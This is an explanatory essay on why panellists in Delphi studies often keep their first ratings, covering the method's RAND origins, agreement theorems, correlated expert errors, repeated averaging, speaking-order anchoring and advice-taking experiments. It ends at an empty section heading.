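# Why experts often keep their first rating in Delphi studies: anchoring, dependence between panellists, and proposed remedies

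## How a Delphi study works and two ways its rounds can fail

The Delphi method is a way to collect the judgements of a group of experts without bringing them together. The experts, called panellists, answer the same questions anonymously in two or more rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone a summary of the group's answers, and each panellist can then keep or revise their own. When data are scarce, people use the method to forecast technology, divide a budget, or settle health care questions that research has left open.

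A Delphi study differs from an ordinary poll in that, after the first round, panellists learn what the others think. Three questions about that stage are easy to confuse: whether opinions changed, whether they converged (moved closer to one another), and whether they became more accurate. Opinions can change a good deal without converging, and they can converge on the wrong answer.

### Origins at RAND

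The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed the Delphi method for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. Two of its researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, asked seven experts to choose, from the viewpoint of a Soviet war planner, which American industries to bomb, and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in their handbook *The Delphi Method*, point out that the alternative was a computer model almost too large for the machines of the day, and that guesses about Soviet policy would have dominated its results anyway.

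*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that the study used five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and their first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the last round, Brown reports, the highest estimate was only about three times the lowest. The experts' choices of targets had only the steel industry in common. When Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the work openly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, they gave its aim as the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. Nobody has been able to check whether the final estimates were also nearer the truth.

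Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a RAND report with the same title as the later handbook, gave three reasons for not simply holding a meeting. The person who talks most sways the group, and how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion is "noise", his word for talk that serves personal or group interests rather than the problem. Groups also press their members to agree. For this last point he relied on the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had people judge something simple after several of his accomplices had each given an obviously wrong answer, to see whether they would go along.

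Brown quotes a similar list from Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. It includes two tendencies with opposite effects: people are unwilling to abandon an opinion they have voiced in public, and they go along with the majority. RAND wanted a procedure that would prevent both.

### From the first questionnaire to the final number

Brown walks through a four-round study with a single question: how many people will there be in the world in the year 2000?

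1. The organisers pick a panel, here specialists in sociology, demography and population growth. Each panellist writes down an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. Everyone sees the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers). They may revise, and they write down their reasons. Those who expected a low figure pointed to birth control and rising prosperity; those who expected a high one pointed to falling death rates and better farming.
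3. Everyone sees the new median and range together with a digest of the reasons on both sides. They say which arguments fail to convince them, and why.
4. Everyone sees the counter-arguments, with majority and minority views set out, and gives a final estimate. The median of these final estimates is the group's answer.

In this fairly rich version, a written reason, or rationale, circulates among the panellists and comes back with their criticism. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), the same Olaf Helmer, described another variant in which only panellists outside the interquartile range have to defend or reconsider their answers. That rule can draw out a panellist who knows something the others don't, but it also lets panellists avoid the extra work by moving towards the middle.

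Studies today are often shorter. *The Delphi method*, in the online forecasting textbook OTexts, suggests 5 to 20 experts and usually two or three rounds, partly because people drop out as the rounds go on. The feedback between rounds also varies. In *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse*, a recent health study, the organisers showed panellists their own previous scores alongside the group's median and interquartile range and a summary of written comments.

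The scoping review *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* distinguishes three main rules for ending a study: stop when the panel reaches consensus, after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers are stable. In OTexts, consensus means only that the spread of answers has shrunk to a satisfactory level. The stability rule is somewhat suspect when experts keep their first ratings, because the answers will be stable whether the panel has debated the question thoroughly or never engaged with the feedback.

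Last comes the aggregate, usually a mean or median in which every panellist counts equally.

### What the four components are for

Dalkey listed three features of the method. Later introductions, such as *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, list four because they treat repeated rounds and the feedback between them as separate features.

Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of dominant individuals. A junior panellist cannot defer to a senior one without knowing which answer is whose. Anonymity should also make it easier for panellists to change their minds, since the others cannot see who has changed an answer.

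Iteration, or repeating the question, gives panellists a chance to change their answers. They may have overlooked something the first time, and a second look can help even before they consider anyone else's view.

Controlled feedback is whatever the organisers choose to show panellists between rounds. Dalkey meant it to reduce noise by giving panellists the group's answers, and perhaps its arguments, without the speeches. But if the organisers share a median without the reasons behind it, panellists can respond only to that number.

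Panellists don't need to agree, because their answers are combined statistically. Dalkey (1967) wrote in *Delphi* that the procedure makes no particular attempt at unanimity and that opinions normally still differ in the final round. A dissenter's answer still counts in the result, so there is less reason to pressure them to change it.

The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel's answers, because everyone on the opposite side of the median from the truth is at least as far off as the median is. When the truth falls inside the range of answers, the median usually beats more than half the panel. Similarly, the mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individuals. Dalkey himself said these guarantees are weak, and they hold just as well for a first-round poll as for a fourth round. He also cautioned that a group holds at least as much misinformation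 as any one of its members.

None of this shows that the components work. *Group Judgment Technology*, the plan for a later research project led by Dalkey, describes anonymity, iteration and controlled feedback as intuitive "fixes" for problems that people had informally observed in meetings. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaire techniques should replace it. The design alone suggests two ways the fixes might fall short. Anonymity lets panellists revise their answers without an audience, but they still remember their first answer (or find it printed on the form). The feedback that replaces the loud voices of a meeting also tells everyone exactly where the majority stands.

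### Forecasts, ratings and the Policy Delphi

Some Delphi questions can eventually be checked against the facts. If panellists estimated the population in 2000, an organiser who kept the records could later score each round against the actual figure. Ratings of importance can't be checked this way. In *Levelling-up summer*, a study of holiday programmes for children, panellists rated importance on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 9 (critically important), and no later event could show whether something deserved a 7 or a 9.

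For ratings like these, and for forecasts too distant to check yet, researchers can measure movement and convergence but not accuracy. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that in such cases "all we can say is that opinions do converge". Many people who use the method work in fields where accuracy can't be checked, and they may be tempted to treat convergence as evidence of accuracy.

Not every Delphi study is meant to produce agreement. Murray Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy question. In his chapter of the handbook, Turoff argues that such a question has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Participants formulate the issue, lay out the options, take initial positions, look for the reasons behind their disagreements, weigh those reasons and then reconsider the options. They rate proposals for desirability and feasibility, which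 often differ, and arguments for importance and for the confidence they deserve. The study produces a list of the options with the case for and against each, which a committee can then use. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely.

Turoff also wanted organisers to find out why panellists disagreed. Two people may differ because one of them lacks information, or because they have different interests. Better feedback can help when information is missing, but there is little reason to expect it to settle a difference in interests, and a panel that stays split for that reason has not failed. In *Levelling-up summer*, the organisers both sought consensus on programme features and costs and explored the range of views on wider policy.

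### Five experts, two rounds

Suppose organisers ask five experts how likely a vaccine is to win approval within three years. The experts answer 10, 20, 25, 40 and 80%. The organisers tell them that the median is 25% and ask again. The experts now answer 15, 20, 25, 35 and 80%.

| First answer | Second answer | First distance from the median | Movement towards it | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
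| 10% | 15% | 15 points | 5 points | 1/3 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 points | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 40% | 35% | 15 points | 5 points | 1/3 |
| 80% | 80% | 55 points | 0 | 0 |

Two of the five changed their answer. Studies of Delphi panels sometimes call such people swingers, and those who keep their answer holdouts.

The last column is the weight of advice, the usual measure of how far a person goes towards someone else's estimate:

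weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A value of 0 means the expert did not move, and 1 means the expert fully adopted the advice, which here is the group median. The measure is undefined for the expert whose first rating already equalled the median, so the average depends on which experts are counted. It is one third for the two swingers, who changed their ratings, and one sixth for all four experts who have a value.

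The spread also fell. The full range went from 70 points to 65, a drop of about 7%, and the interquartile range went from 20 points (20 to 40%) to 15 (20 to 35%), a drop of a quarter. The panellists moved and converged slightly, but the median is still 25% and the mean is still 35%, so their collective forecast is no more or less accurate than before.

The rounds could have failed in two ways. One is that experts do not change their opinions when given good reasons. Suppose the 10% expert had written that the manufacturer has halted its main trial, the organisers had passed this on, and the 80% expert had read it and stayed at 80% without a counterargument. The other is that experts change their opinions only to move closer to the majority. Suppose the 40% expert went down to 35% just because most of the others were lower, and would have done so whether or not those others knew anything about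 vaccines.

We can't tell from the table which of these happened, if either did. In 1967 Dalkey named three forces behind convergence (social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passing between panellists) and admitted that he could not yet tell how much each contributed. The problem is worse when the feedback is only a median, because it gives panellists almost no reason to move away from the middle. Perhaps the expert who answered 80% knows that the regulator has already promised a fast review. The other four should then raise their estimates, away from the median, but they have no way of learning about the promise.

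A panel can also appear to converge when nobody has changed their mind. Linstone and Turoff warn that if organisers ignore disagreement, discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus. If the expert who answered 80% quits after the first round, the remaining second-round answers span 20 points instead of 65, and the mean drops from 35% to just under 24%.

Conformity is when a panellist moves towards the majority view because it is the majority view, without a new reason. Groupthink is a property of the whole group. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe it as paying more attention to the group's cohesion than to accuracy, and it usually suppresses doubts and minority views. Panellists who never meet presumably have less cohesion to protect than a cabinet does, so conformity is the more likely problem in a Delphi study.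 Bolger and colleagues want panels to produce "virtuous" opinion change, meaning change for the better, but this standard doesn't specify how much opinions should change.

The opposite fault is anchoring on one's first answer, which means staying closer to it than the new information warrants. In the classic anchoring effect, an arbitrary number, such as one from a spun wheel, pulls people's estimates towards it. A panellist's first answer, however, reflects what they knew about the question when they gave it, so an expert who knows much more than the rest of the panel should barely move on seeing the median. The zero beside the 80% expert therefore doesn't prove an error. Judging that would require knowing how far the expert should have moved, which depends on how strong the other four ratings are as evidence.

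## What another expert's rating is worth as evidence

A colleague's rating is evidence because the colleague presumably had reasons for it. If a well-informed expert puts the chance of a vaccine's approval at 80%, there is probably some evidence for approval, even if nobody explains what it is. How far a panellist should adjust their own rating depends on how good the colleague's information is and how much of it the panellist already has.

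### Agreement through numbers alone

In the best-known theoretical result on this question, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people share a prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Two people share a prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. Their posteriors are the probabilities they hold after learning more, and these may differ if they learn different things. A fact is common knowledge between them when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

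Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with John and Mary, who see a car speed away and estimate its age. Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate is X years and Mary's is Y. Many situations fit that description. In some John had a clear view, in others he knows a lot about cars, but in all of them he estimates X. Someone with John's prior who knew only that one of these situations was the real one would therefore estimate X too. By the same reasoning, someone with Mary's prior who knew only this would estimate Y. Since the priors and the information are the same, X equals Y.

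*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two people can come to agree on a probability. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other's. If each can distinguish only finitely many situations, they end up with the same probability without having to give reasons.

The two economists constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for as many rounds as one likes and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they describe a conversation in which each person announces 1/4 twice, and then both settle on 3/4. The repetitions carry information because they rule out situations in which the speaker would have announced 0 or 1. They also proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people, unless somebody announces 0 or 1 and the other person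 doesn't immediately agree. A Delphi organiser therefore can't conclude from the numbers alone that an expert who never changes their rating is irrational.

People can also agree without having used all the information they hold between them. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two people who each see one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both start at 50%, so they agree before either has spoken, even though they would know the answer if they showed each other their bits.

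Frongillo and his colleagues proved that agreement brings accuracy when the two people's information consists of substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Accuracy here means closeness to what the two would believe if they pooled everything, which could still be wrong. Two experts who have read overlapping trial reports probably hold substitutes. But if one expert knows a vaccine's side effects and another knows which side effects the regulator tolerates, each fact is nearly useless without the other, and taking the median of the experts' probabilities won't combine the two facts.

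Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regard such failures as rare. They showed that in almost all cases, a single exchange of probabilities brings both people to the probability they would have reached by pooling their information, because an exact probability nearly always reveals what the speaker knows. Panellists who round to the nearest 5%, or who rate importance from 1 to 9, reveal much less.

### Which assumptions a panel meets

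According to Cowen and Hanson, many of Aumann's assumptions can be weakened without much effect on his result. People need not be quite certain of each other's opinions or reason perfectly, but the result fails without a common prior.

Panellists probably don't share a common prior. Organisers often recruit from several disciplines because an economist and an engineer will interpret the same facts differently. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson considers the reply that if different teachers or careers gave two people different priors, they had the same prior before those influences. They now differ only in experience, which is information they could exchange. He traces such differences back to their genes and asks how much confidence anyone should place in an opinion that different genes would have reversed. That is a fair challenge to a stubborn panellist, but it doesn't help an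 organiser, who can't undo decades of training in three rounds. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2009) model people with different priors who communicate repeatedly until their beliefs are public, and who can still disagree afterwards. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, shows that even ideally rational people can move further apart on shared evidence.

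Honest reporting is a more reasonable assumption, since anonymity removes some of the reasons to distort an answer. But a panellist who wants a high final figure can still exaggerate.

Common knowledge is the assumption that depends most on the organisers. Cowen and Hanson cite a theorem by McKelvey and Page under which panellists need to see only a single public statistic, as long as it rises whenever anyone's estimate rises. A mean meets this condition, but a median can stay the same when an estimate rises. In the vaccine panel of five, whose first answers were 10, 20, 25, 40 and 80%, the last expert could have answered 95% and the median would still have been 25%. The usual Delphi feedback falls short of what the theorem requires. Panellists also have to believe that the others are answering rationally, and that the others believe the same of them, which is difficult when they are anonymous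 strangers.

Aaronson found that the number of messages two people need to reach approximate agreement doesn't depend on how much they know. On the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for them to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. To come within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, they would need roughly 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. This is an upper bound, and many conversations would need far fewer, but a Delphi study has only two or three rounds.

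Aaronson also gives an example of how far real conversation is from the theory. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both meet the theory's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be, on average, 90%. He might go to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't be able to predict that he will stay below her estimate, as people easily can in real disagreements.

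Cowen and Hanson argue that people hold priors that favour their own reasoning, but disapprove of such priors in everyone else. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) offer a somewhat more charitable explanation. Subjects in their experiment discounted information they got through other people's actions, but not the same information when they saw it directly, perhaps because they doubted the others' skill at making decisions. Delphi panellists who see a median of other people's ratings are getting the kind of information these subjects discounted.

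### Twenty judges who count as two

Agreement theorems don't determine how far a given panellist should move. Suppose each expert estimates a number, has no systematic bias, and wants to minimise expected squared error. How far a panellist should move then depends on how much the experts' errors have in common.

Experts' errors are not independent when the experts attended the same courses, rely on the same dataset or read the same review. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied dependence that comes from shared information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they found that number by calculating how many independent experts would have to be consulted to leave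 the same error as the dependent experts.

The derivation is short when all n judges are equally accurate and any two of their errors have the same correlation r. Call the variance of one judge's error σ². The variance of the mean's error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

If m judges were fully independent, the variance of their mean's error would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

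m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 20 judges and a correlation r of 0.5, m is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. However many judges are added, m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. When r is positive, it can be read as the share of squared error that all the judges have in common. Averaging reduces only the rest of the error.

The correlation r is between experts' errors, not their answers. Two excellent forecasters will give similar answers across many questions because both are close to the truth, and that similarity is no reason to discount them. Estimating r requires knowing the true values. Ratings of importance have none, so an organiser can suspect that a panel of 20 provides only as much evidence as two independent experts, but can't measure r to check.

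Studies of dependence between experts tend to find that it is large. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If their errors are correlated to that degree, five managers provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and 20 provide about as much as 1.6. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters, where averaging over more forecasters improves accuracy but the gain from each extra one shrinks sharply. Yet Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical methods for combining experts' judgements assume that the experts are independent.

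### How far a panellist should move

If 20 panellists are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r, the best estimate is the plain mean of all 20 answers. Each panellist should therefore give a weight of 0.95 to the mean of the other 19 and 0.05 to their own answer, whether r is 0 or 0.9. A high correlation is not by itself a reason for panellists to stay closer to their first answers.

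Adopting the mean of all 20 ratings helps a panellist less as the correlation between panellists, r, rises. It cuts expected squared error by 95% when r is 0, by about 48% when r is 0.5 and by less than 10% when r is 0.9. A panellist who gives the others a weight of 0.3 gets just over half of the available improvement in each case. Giving the others too little weight is the same mistake in every such panel, but it loses little accuracy when r is high.

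The best weight for the others' mean rating does fall when their errors are correlated with one another but not with the panellist's. If 19 of the 20 experts trained in the same department and the twentieth came from elsewhere, the 19 count as m independent peers, where m is given by the formula with n = 19. The twentieth should then give their mean a weight of m ÷ (m + 1).

| Correlation among the 19 peers | Effective number of peers | Best weight on their mean | How precise the outsider must be, relative to one peer, for a weight of 0.3 to be right |
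|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.95 | 44 times |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 6.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 4.4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.3 times |

Even when the 19 are completely redundant, they deserve the weight of one good colleague, which is a half. The last column drops the assumption that the outsider is only as accurate as a peer. Precision here is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An outsider who moves 0.3 of the way towards a fully redundant panel is acting as if their own estimate were about 2.3 times as precise as a peer's. For one specialist among generalists that is believable. It can't be true of everybody on the panel at once, so if most panellists move that little, most of them are probably wrong to. (The weights that people actually use are a matter for experiments.)

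A weight of zero can also be right. Let s² be the variance of the panellist's own error, v the variance of the error in the peers' mean, and c the covariance between the two errors. The best weight on the peers' mean is

(s² − c) ÷ (s² + v − 2c).

Suppose the panellist once published an estimate, and the other 19 only half-remember it, having done no work of their own. Their ratings are then the panellist's rating plus noise, so c equals s², the numerator is zero, and the panellist should ignore all 19. If instead the panellist only half-remembers the others' figure, c equals v and the best weight on their figure is 1. The numbers on the feedback form might look the same in both cases.

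If the five experts on the vaccine panel are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated, each expert's best second answer is the mean, 35%. The expert who said 80% should come down by 45 points, and the one who said 10% should go up by 25. Each can expect to become more accurate by moving to the mean. If all five did this, they would agree completely, but the mean would still be 35%, so an organiser who reports the mean would gain nothing from the second round. The mean would typically improve only if the less accurate panellists moved further than the more accurate ones, or if someone learned something new.

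Averaging can fall short when the answers are probabilities, because separate evidence can add up. Suppose two doctors both start at 50%, and independent test results move each of them to 70%. Together the results justify about 84%, which no weighted average of their answers could produce. If the doctors had read the same result, 70% would be correct. Dependence therefore affects how far the group should go beyond the individual answers.

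None of this requires organisers to calculate a separate weight for each expert. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) sets out conditions under which unequal weights beat straight averaging, but these are hard to meet with little data. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests that simple methods work so well in practice because errors in estimating skill and correlation can outweigh the benefit of unequal weights.

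### Peers who disagree

These calculations assume that everyone's accuracy is known. Philosophers have mostly argued about a case in which accuracy is also in dispute. In this case, two people who regard each other as epistemic peers, equally well informed and equally good at weighing evidence, discover that they disagree.

On the equal weight view, which the philosopher Adam Elga defended in 2007, two peers who disagree should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, treat this as averaging, so if one peer says 10% and the other 40%, both should move to 25%. The main argument for the view is symmetry. Before the disagreement, neither peer had reason to think the other more likely to be wrong, and the fact that an opinion is one's own is not a reason to favour it.

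Thomas Kelly, whom Hartmann and Rafiee Rad cite among the critics, defends the total evidence view, which counts a peer's opinion as evidence alongside the original evidence both experts saw. Suppose two experts read the same trial report, which supports a rating of 10%. One reads it correctly and says 10%, while the other misreads it and says 40%. On Kelly's view, the first should move a little, perhaps to 15%, and the second should move much further. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 25%, regardless of how well each read the report.

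On the steadfast view, people may keep their opinion if their reasons still seem good to them when they reconsider. They can examine those reasons directly, but the peer may have given them only a number.

The central question is whether an expert may use the disputed reasoning to conclude that a peer has made a mistake. Kelly's position implies that an expert who read the report correctly may. But an expert who misread it feels just as entitled to do so, and neither can tell by introspection which of them misread it. Giving both ratings equal weight protects both experts from overconfidence, but makes the better reader's rating less accurate.

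The feedback in a Delphi study partly determines which view of disagreement a panellist can follow. Panellists who see only the median can either defer to it or discount it. If they also see written rationales, they can check whether the others noticed something they missed, as the total evidence view requires.

### Repeated averaging

Splitting the difference once is simple enough. The statistician Morris DeGroot, in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in a 1981 book, worked out what happens when a whole group keeps doing it. Each member assigns weights to everyone, including themselves, that add up to 1. In every round, all the members replace their estimates with the weighted average of the group's current estimates. If W is the table of weights and x(0) the list of first estimates, then after k rounds the estimates are

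x(k) = Wᵏ x(0).

Suppose two experts start at 20% and 80%. In each round, the first gives a weight of 0.8 to their own estimate and 0.2 to the other's, while the second gives 0.6 to their own and 0.4 to the other's. Their estimates are 32% and 56% after one round, 36.8% and 46.4% after two, and eventually converge on 40%. In this model, the first expert has twice as much influence on the final figure as the second, only because the first was more reluctant to move, regardless of what either expert knows. If the first expert had refused to move at all, the group would have ended at 20%.

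Lehrer and Wagner saw this as a model of rational consensus. If the weights express how much the members respect one another's judgement, someone who refuses to average is ignoring their own assessment of their colleagues. Disagreement eventually disappears as long as the weights link everyone to everyone else, at least indirectly, and people give themselves some but not all of the weight. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad object that this is too strong, since rational people can remain divided when uncertainty is high. They also point out that the model takes the weights as given, although a rational person would presumably base them on how reliable the others are.

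The more serious objection is that averaging ignores reasons. Suppose the 80% expert on the vaccine panel does know of a promised fast review. If the panel only averages, the promise affects the result only through that expert's number, and the expert lowers the estimate instead of persuading the others to raise theirs. Averaging also counts some opinions twice. By the second round, the 56% in the example already includes some of the first expert's original 20%, but the first expert weights it as if it were a fresh opinion. Bradley, in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, argues that averaging methods should be judged in light of what public deliberation would do, which he models as learning from others.

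### Whoever speaks first

Deliberation has its own problem because people speak one after another, and each estimate changes the ones announced after it. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad modelled a group in which everyone has a private estimate, means well, and regards the others as peers. The first member announces an estimate, and all the others move halfway towards it. The second member then announces an estimate that is already half the first member's, and everyone else moves halfway towards that. They continue round the table until they agree.

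The group always reaches consensus, but the members' original estimates don't count equally towards it. In a group of n, the weight of the i-th speaker's estimate is proportional to 2 to the power n − i, so each speaker counts twice as much as the next. With five members the weights are 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31. The first speaker's estimate gets just over half the total weight, however large the group is.

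If the vaccine experts deliberated like this and spoke in ascending order, from 10% to 80%, they would settle on about 19%. If the 80% expert spoke first and the rest followed in ascending order, they would settle on about 49%, even though everyone's opinions and willingness to listen were the same.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call this anchoring, but the bias in their model comes from the order of speaking, not from people keeping to their own first answers. They also simulated groups whose members differ in reliability and can judge one another's reliability only roughly. Depending on how the speaker and listener compared in reliability, the listener ignored the speaker's view, moved a quarter, half or three quarters of the way towards it, or adopted it entirely. The first speaker still had an outsized influence in a group where that speaker's reliability was 0.6 and everyone else's was 0.9.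 Moving one highly reliable member from first place to the middle or the end considerably reduced that member's influence.

Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy's *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* found something similar in simulated groups that ranked three options instead of estimating a number. In groups of three, the final ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's original ranking as to anyone else's in about 54% of runs. The figure was about 25% for members who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight with the others. In groups of 26 or more, it was 35 to 37% for the first speaker and about 8% for those other members. Carrying the most weight was a bigger advantage than speaking first when groups had three members, but not when they had seven.

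These are models, and Hartmann and Rafiee Rad say they searched for established empirical evidence of this effect and found none. Real listeners also probably don't move halfway towards each speaker. But order can matter even to perfectly rational people who don't average. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives an example in which an event has happened and two people hold different clues about it. If one of them speaks first, that person's stated probability reveals the clue, and both become certain that the event happened. If the other speaks first, both say 50% and have nothing more to learn from each other.

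Delphi rounds have no speaking order because panellists answer simultaneously. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad note that the anchoring effect they describe can't arise in the Lehrer-Wagner model either, because all the members update at once. This protection depends on the organisers keeping the rounds separate. If panellists could log in whenever they liked and see a running median, those who answered early would be in the same position as first speakers.

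Simultaneous answers also prevent what economists call an information cascade. Richardson, Davis and Keil, in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, illustrate one with a choice between two burger restaurants. Alice's own evidence favours one, but she sees Bob and Carol choose the other, reasonably assumes they had evidence too, and follows them. The next person sees three people agree, although Alice's choice added no evidence. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, participants trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard one another's answers as when they had answered in private.

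Simultaneous answering stops panellists from influencing each other only in the first round, and it doesn't remove the dependence that comes from having used the same textbook or dataset before the study. Suppose the experts who first answered 10% and 40% both answer 25% in the second round because the median was 25%. Three of the five experts now give the same figure, but the panel has learned nothing new about the vaccine.

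## Experiments on taking advice: why people keep their first estimate

To measure how far people move towards someone else's estimate, psychologists have used an experiment that works like the smallest possible Delphi study. One person, called the judge, answers a question, sees one answer from another source, called the adviser, and then answers again.

### One question, two estimates

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After they had answered all the questions, a computer showed them each question again, with their first estimate beside an adviser's, and asked for a final estimate. In Yaniv's example, a participant who answered 1905 sees an adviser's estimate of 1830. Participants could ignore the adviser, and earned a small bonus if their final estimate was more accurate than average.

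The canal opened in 1869. A participant who moves 27% of the way towards the adviser's guess answers 1885, which is 16 years off instead of 36. One who averages the two guesses comes within two years of the correct date, because the guesses happen to fall on either side of it.

The average weight of advice among Yaniv's 30 student judges was 0.27. The advisers were earlier participants from the same student population and, if anything, slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years against the judges' 56. Yet 28 of the 30 judges gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44.

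Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already named this habit egocentric discounting, meaning that people give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies. Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. In the first study, participants saw the correct answer after each revision, so they could judge how good the advice was. They still discounted it about as much as Yaniv's students later did without seeing the answers. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but discounted both. They also quickly formed a view of an adviser, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

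Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 datasets from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants, in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022). They estimated the average weight at 0.39, noticeably higher than Yaniv's figure. The true average is probably somewhat lower, because they found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published. Researchers also usually record a weight of 0 when somebody moves away from the advice, which raises the average slightly.

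Information about the adviser made the most difference. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the adviser's when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Even 48% is low if the adviser is the better judge, because the better judge's estimate should get more than half the weight.

### What an average weight hides

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mostly either choose one of the two estimates, their own or the adviser's, or average them. The typical shift of about 30% towards the advice (a weight of 0.3), which Bailey and colleagues cite from the same paper, is therefore an average of these different responses and doesn't show that most people move only a little.

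These habits have different consequences for accuracy. Suppose the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, neither has a systematic bias, and the judge can't tell whose estimate is better on a given question. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the expected squared error falls by a share of the largest possible reduction equal to

4w(1 − w).

This reaches 100% when w is a half, and it holds whatever the correlation between the two people's errors, as long as they are not perfectly correlated. Here are three judges who all have an average weight of 0.3:

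| Habit | Average weight of advice | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 30% of the way on every question | 0.3 | 84% |
| Ignores the advice on 4 questions in 10 and splits the difference on 6 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Ignores the advice on 7 questions in 10 and adopts it on 3 | 0.3 | 0% |

A judge who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice gets most of the possible gain from averaging. A judge who always moved 39% of the way, the average Bailey and colleagues found, would get 95% of it. A judge who switches between ignoring the advice and adopting it outright gains nothing, because replacing one estimate with an equally good one doesn't cancel any errors.

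Choosing one estimate can work better than averaging the two when one person is much more accurate and the judge can tell who it is. Soll and Larrick's PAR model compares the two strategies using probability, accuracy and redundancy, which are roughly how likely the judge is to pick the better estimate, how much better it is, and how far the two estimates repeat the same information.

In Yaniv's data, only 20% of the 450 answers were close to an even split, with weights of 0.4 to 0.6. Another 58% had weights of 0.3 or less, and 22% had weights of 0.7 or more. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three sets of advice experiments and found three peaks in the weights in each set. He models the judge as first deciding quickly whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then working out how far to go only if the decision is to compromise.

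In the most recent meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Jessica Helmer (not Olaf Helmer of RAND), Ventura and colleagues applied this two-stage model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that, overall, people most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But responses varied a great deal across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

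A panellist who keeps their first rating in a Delphi study may therefore have considered the group's answer and rejected it, or may have quickly decided to ignore it, and the final rating is the same in both cases.

### Access to one's own reasons

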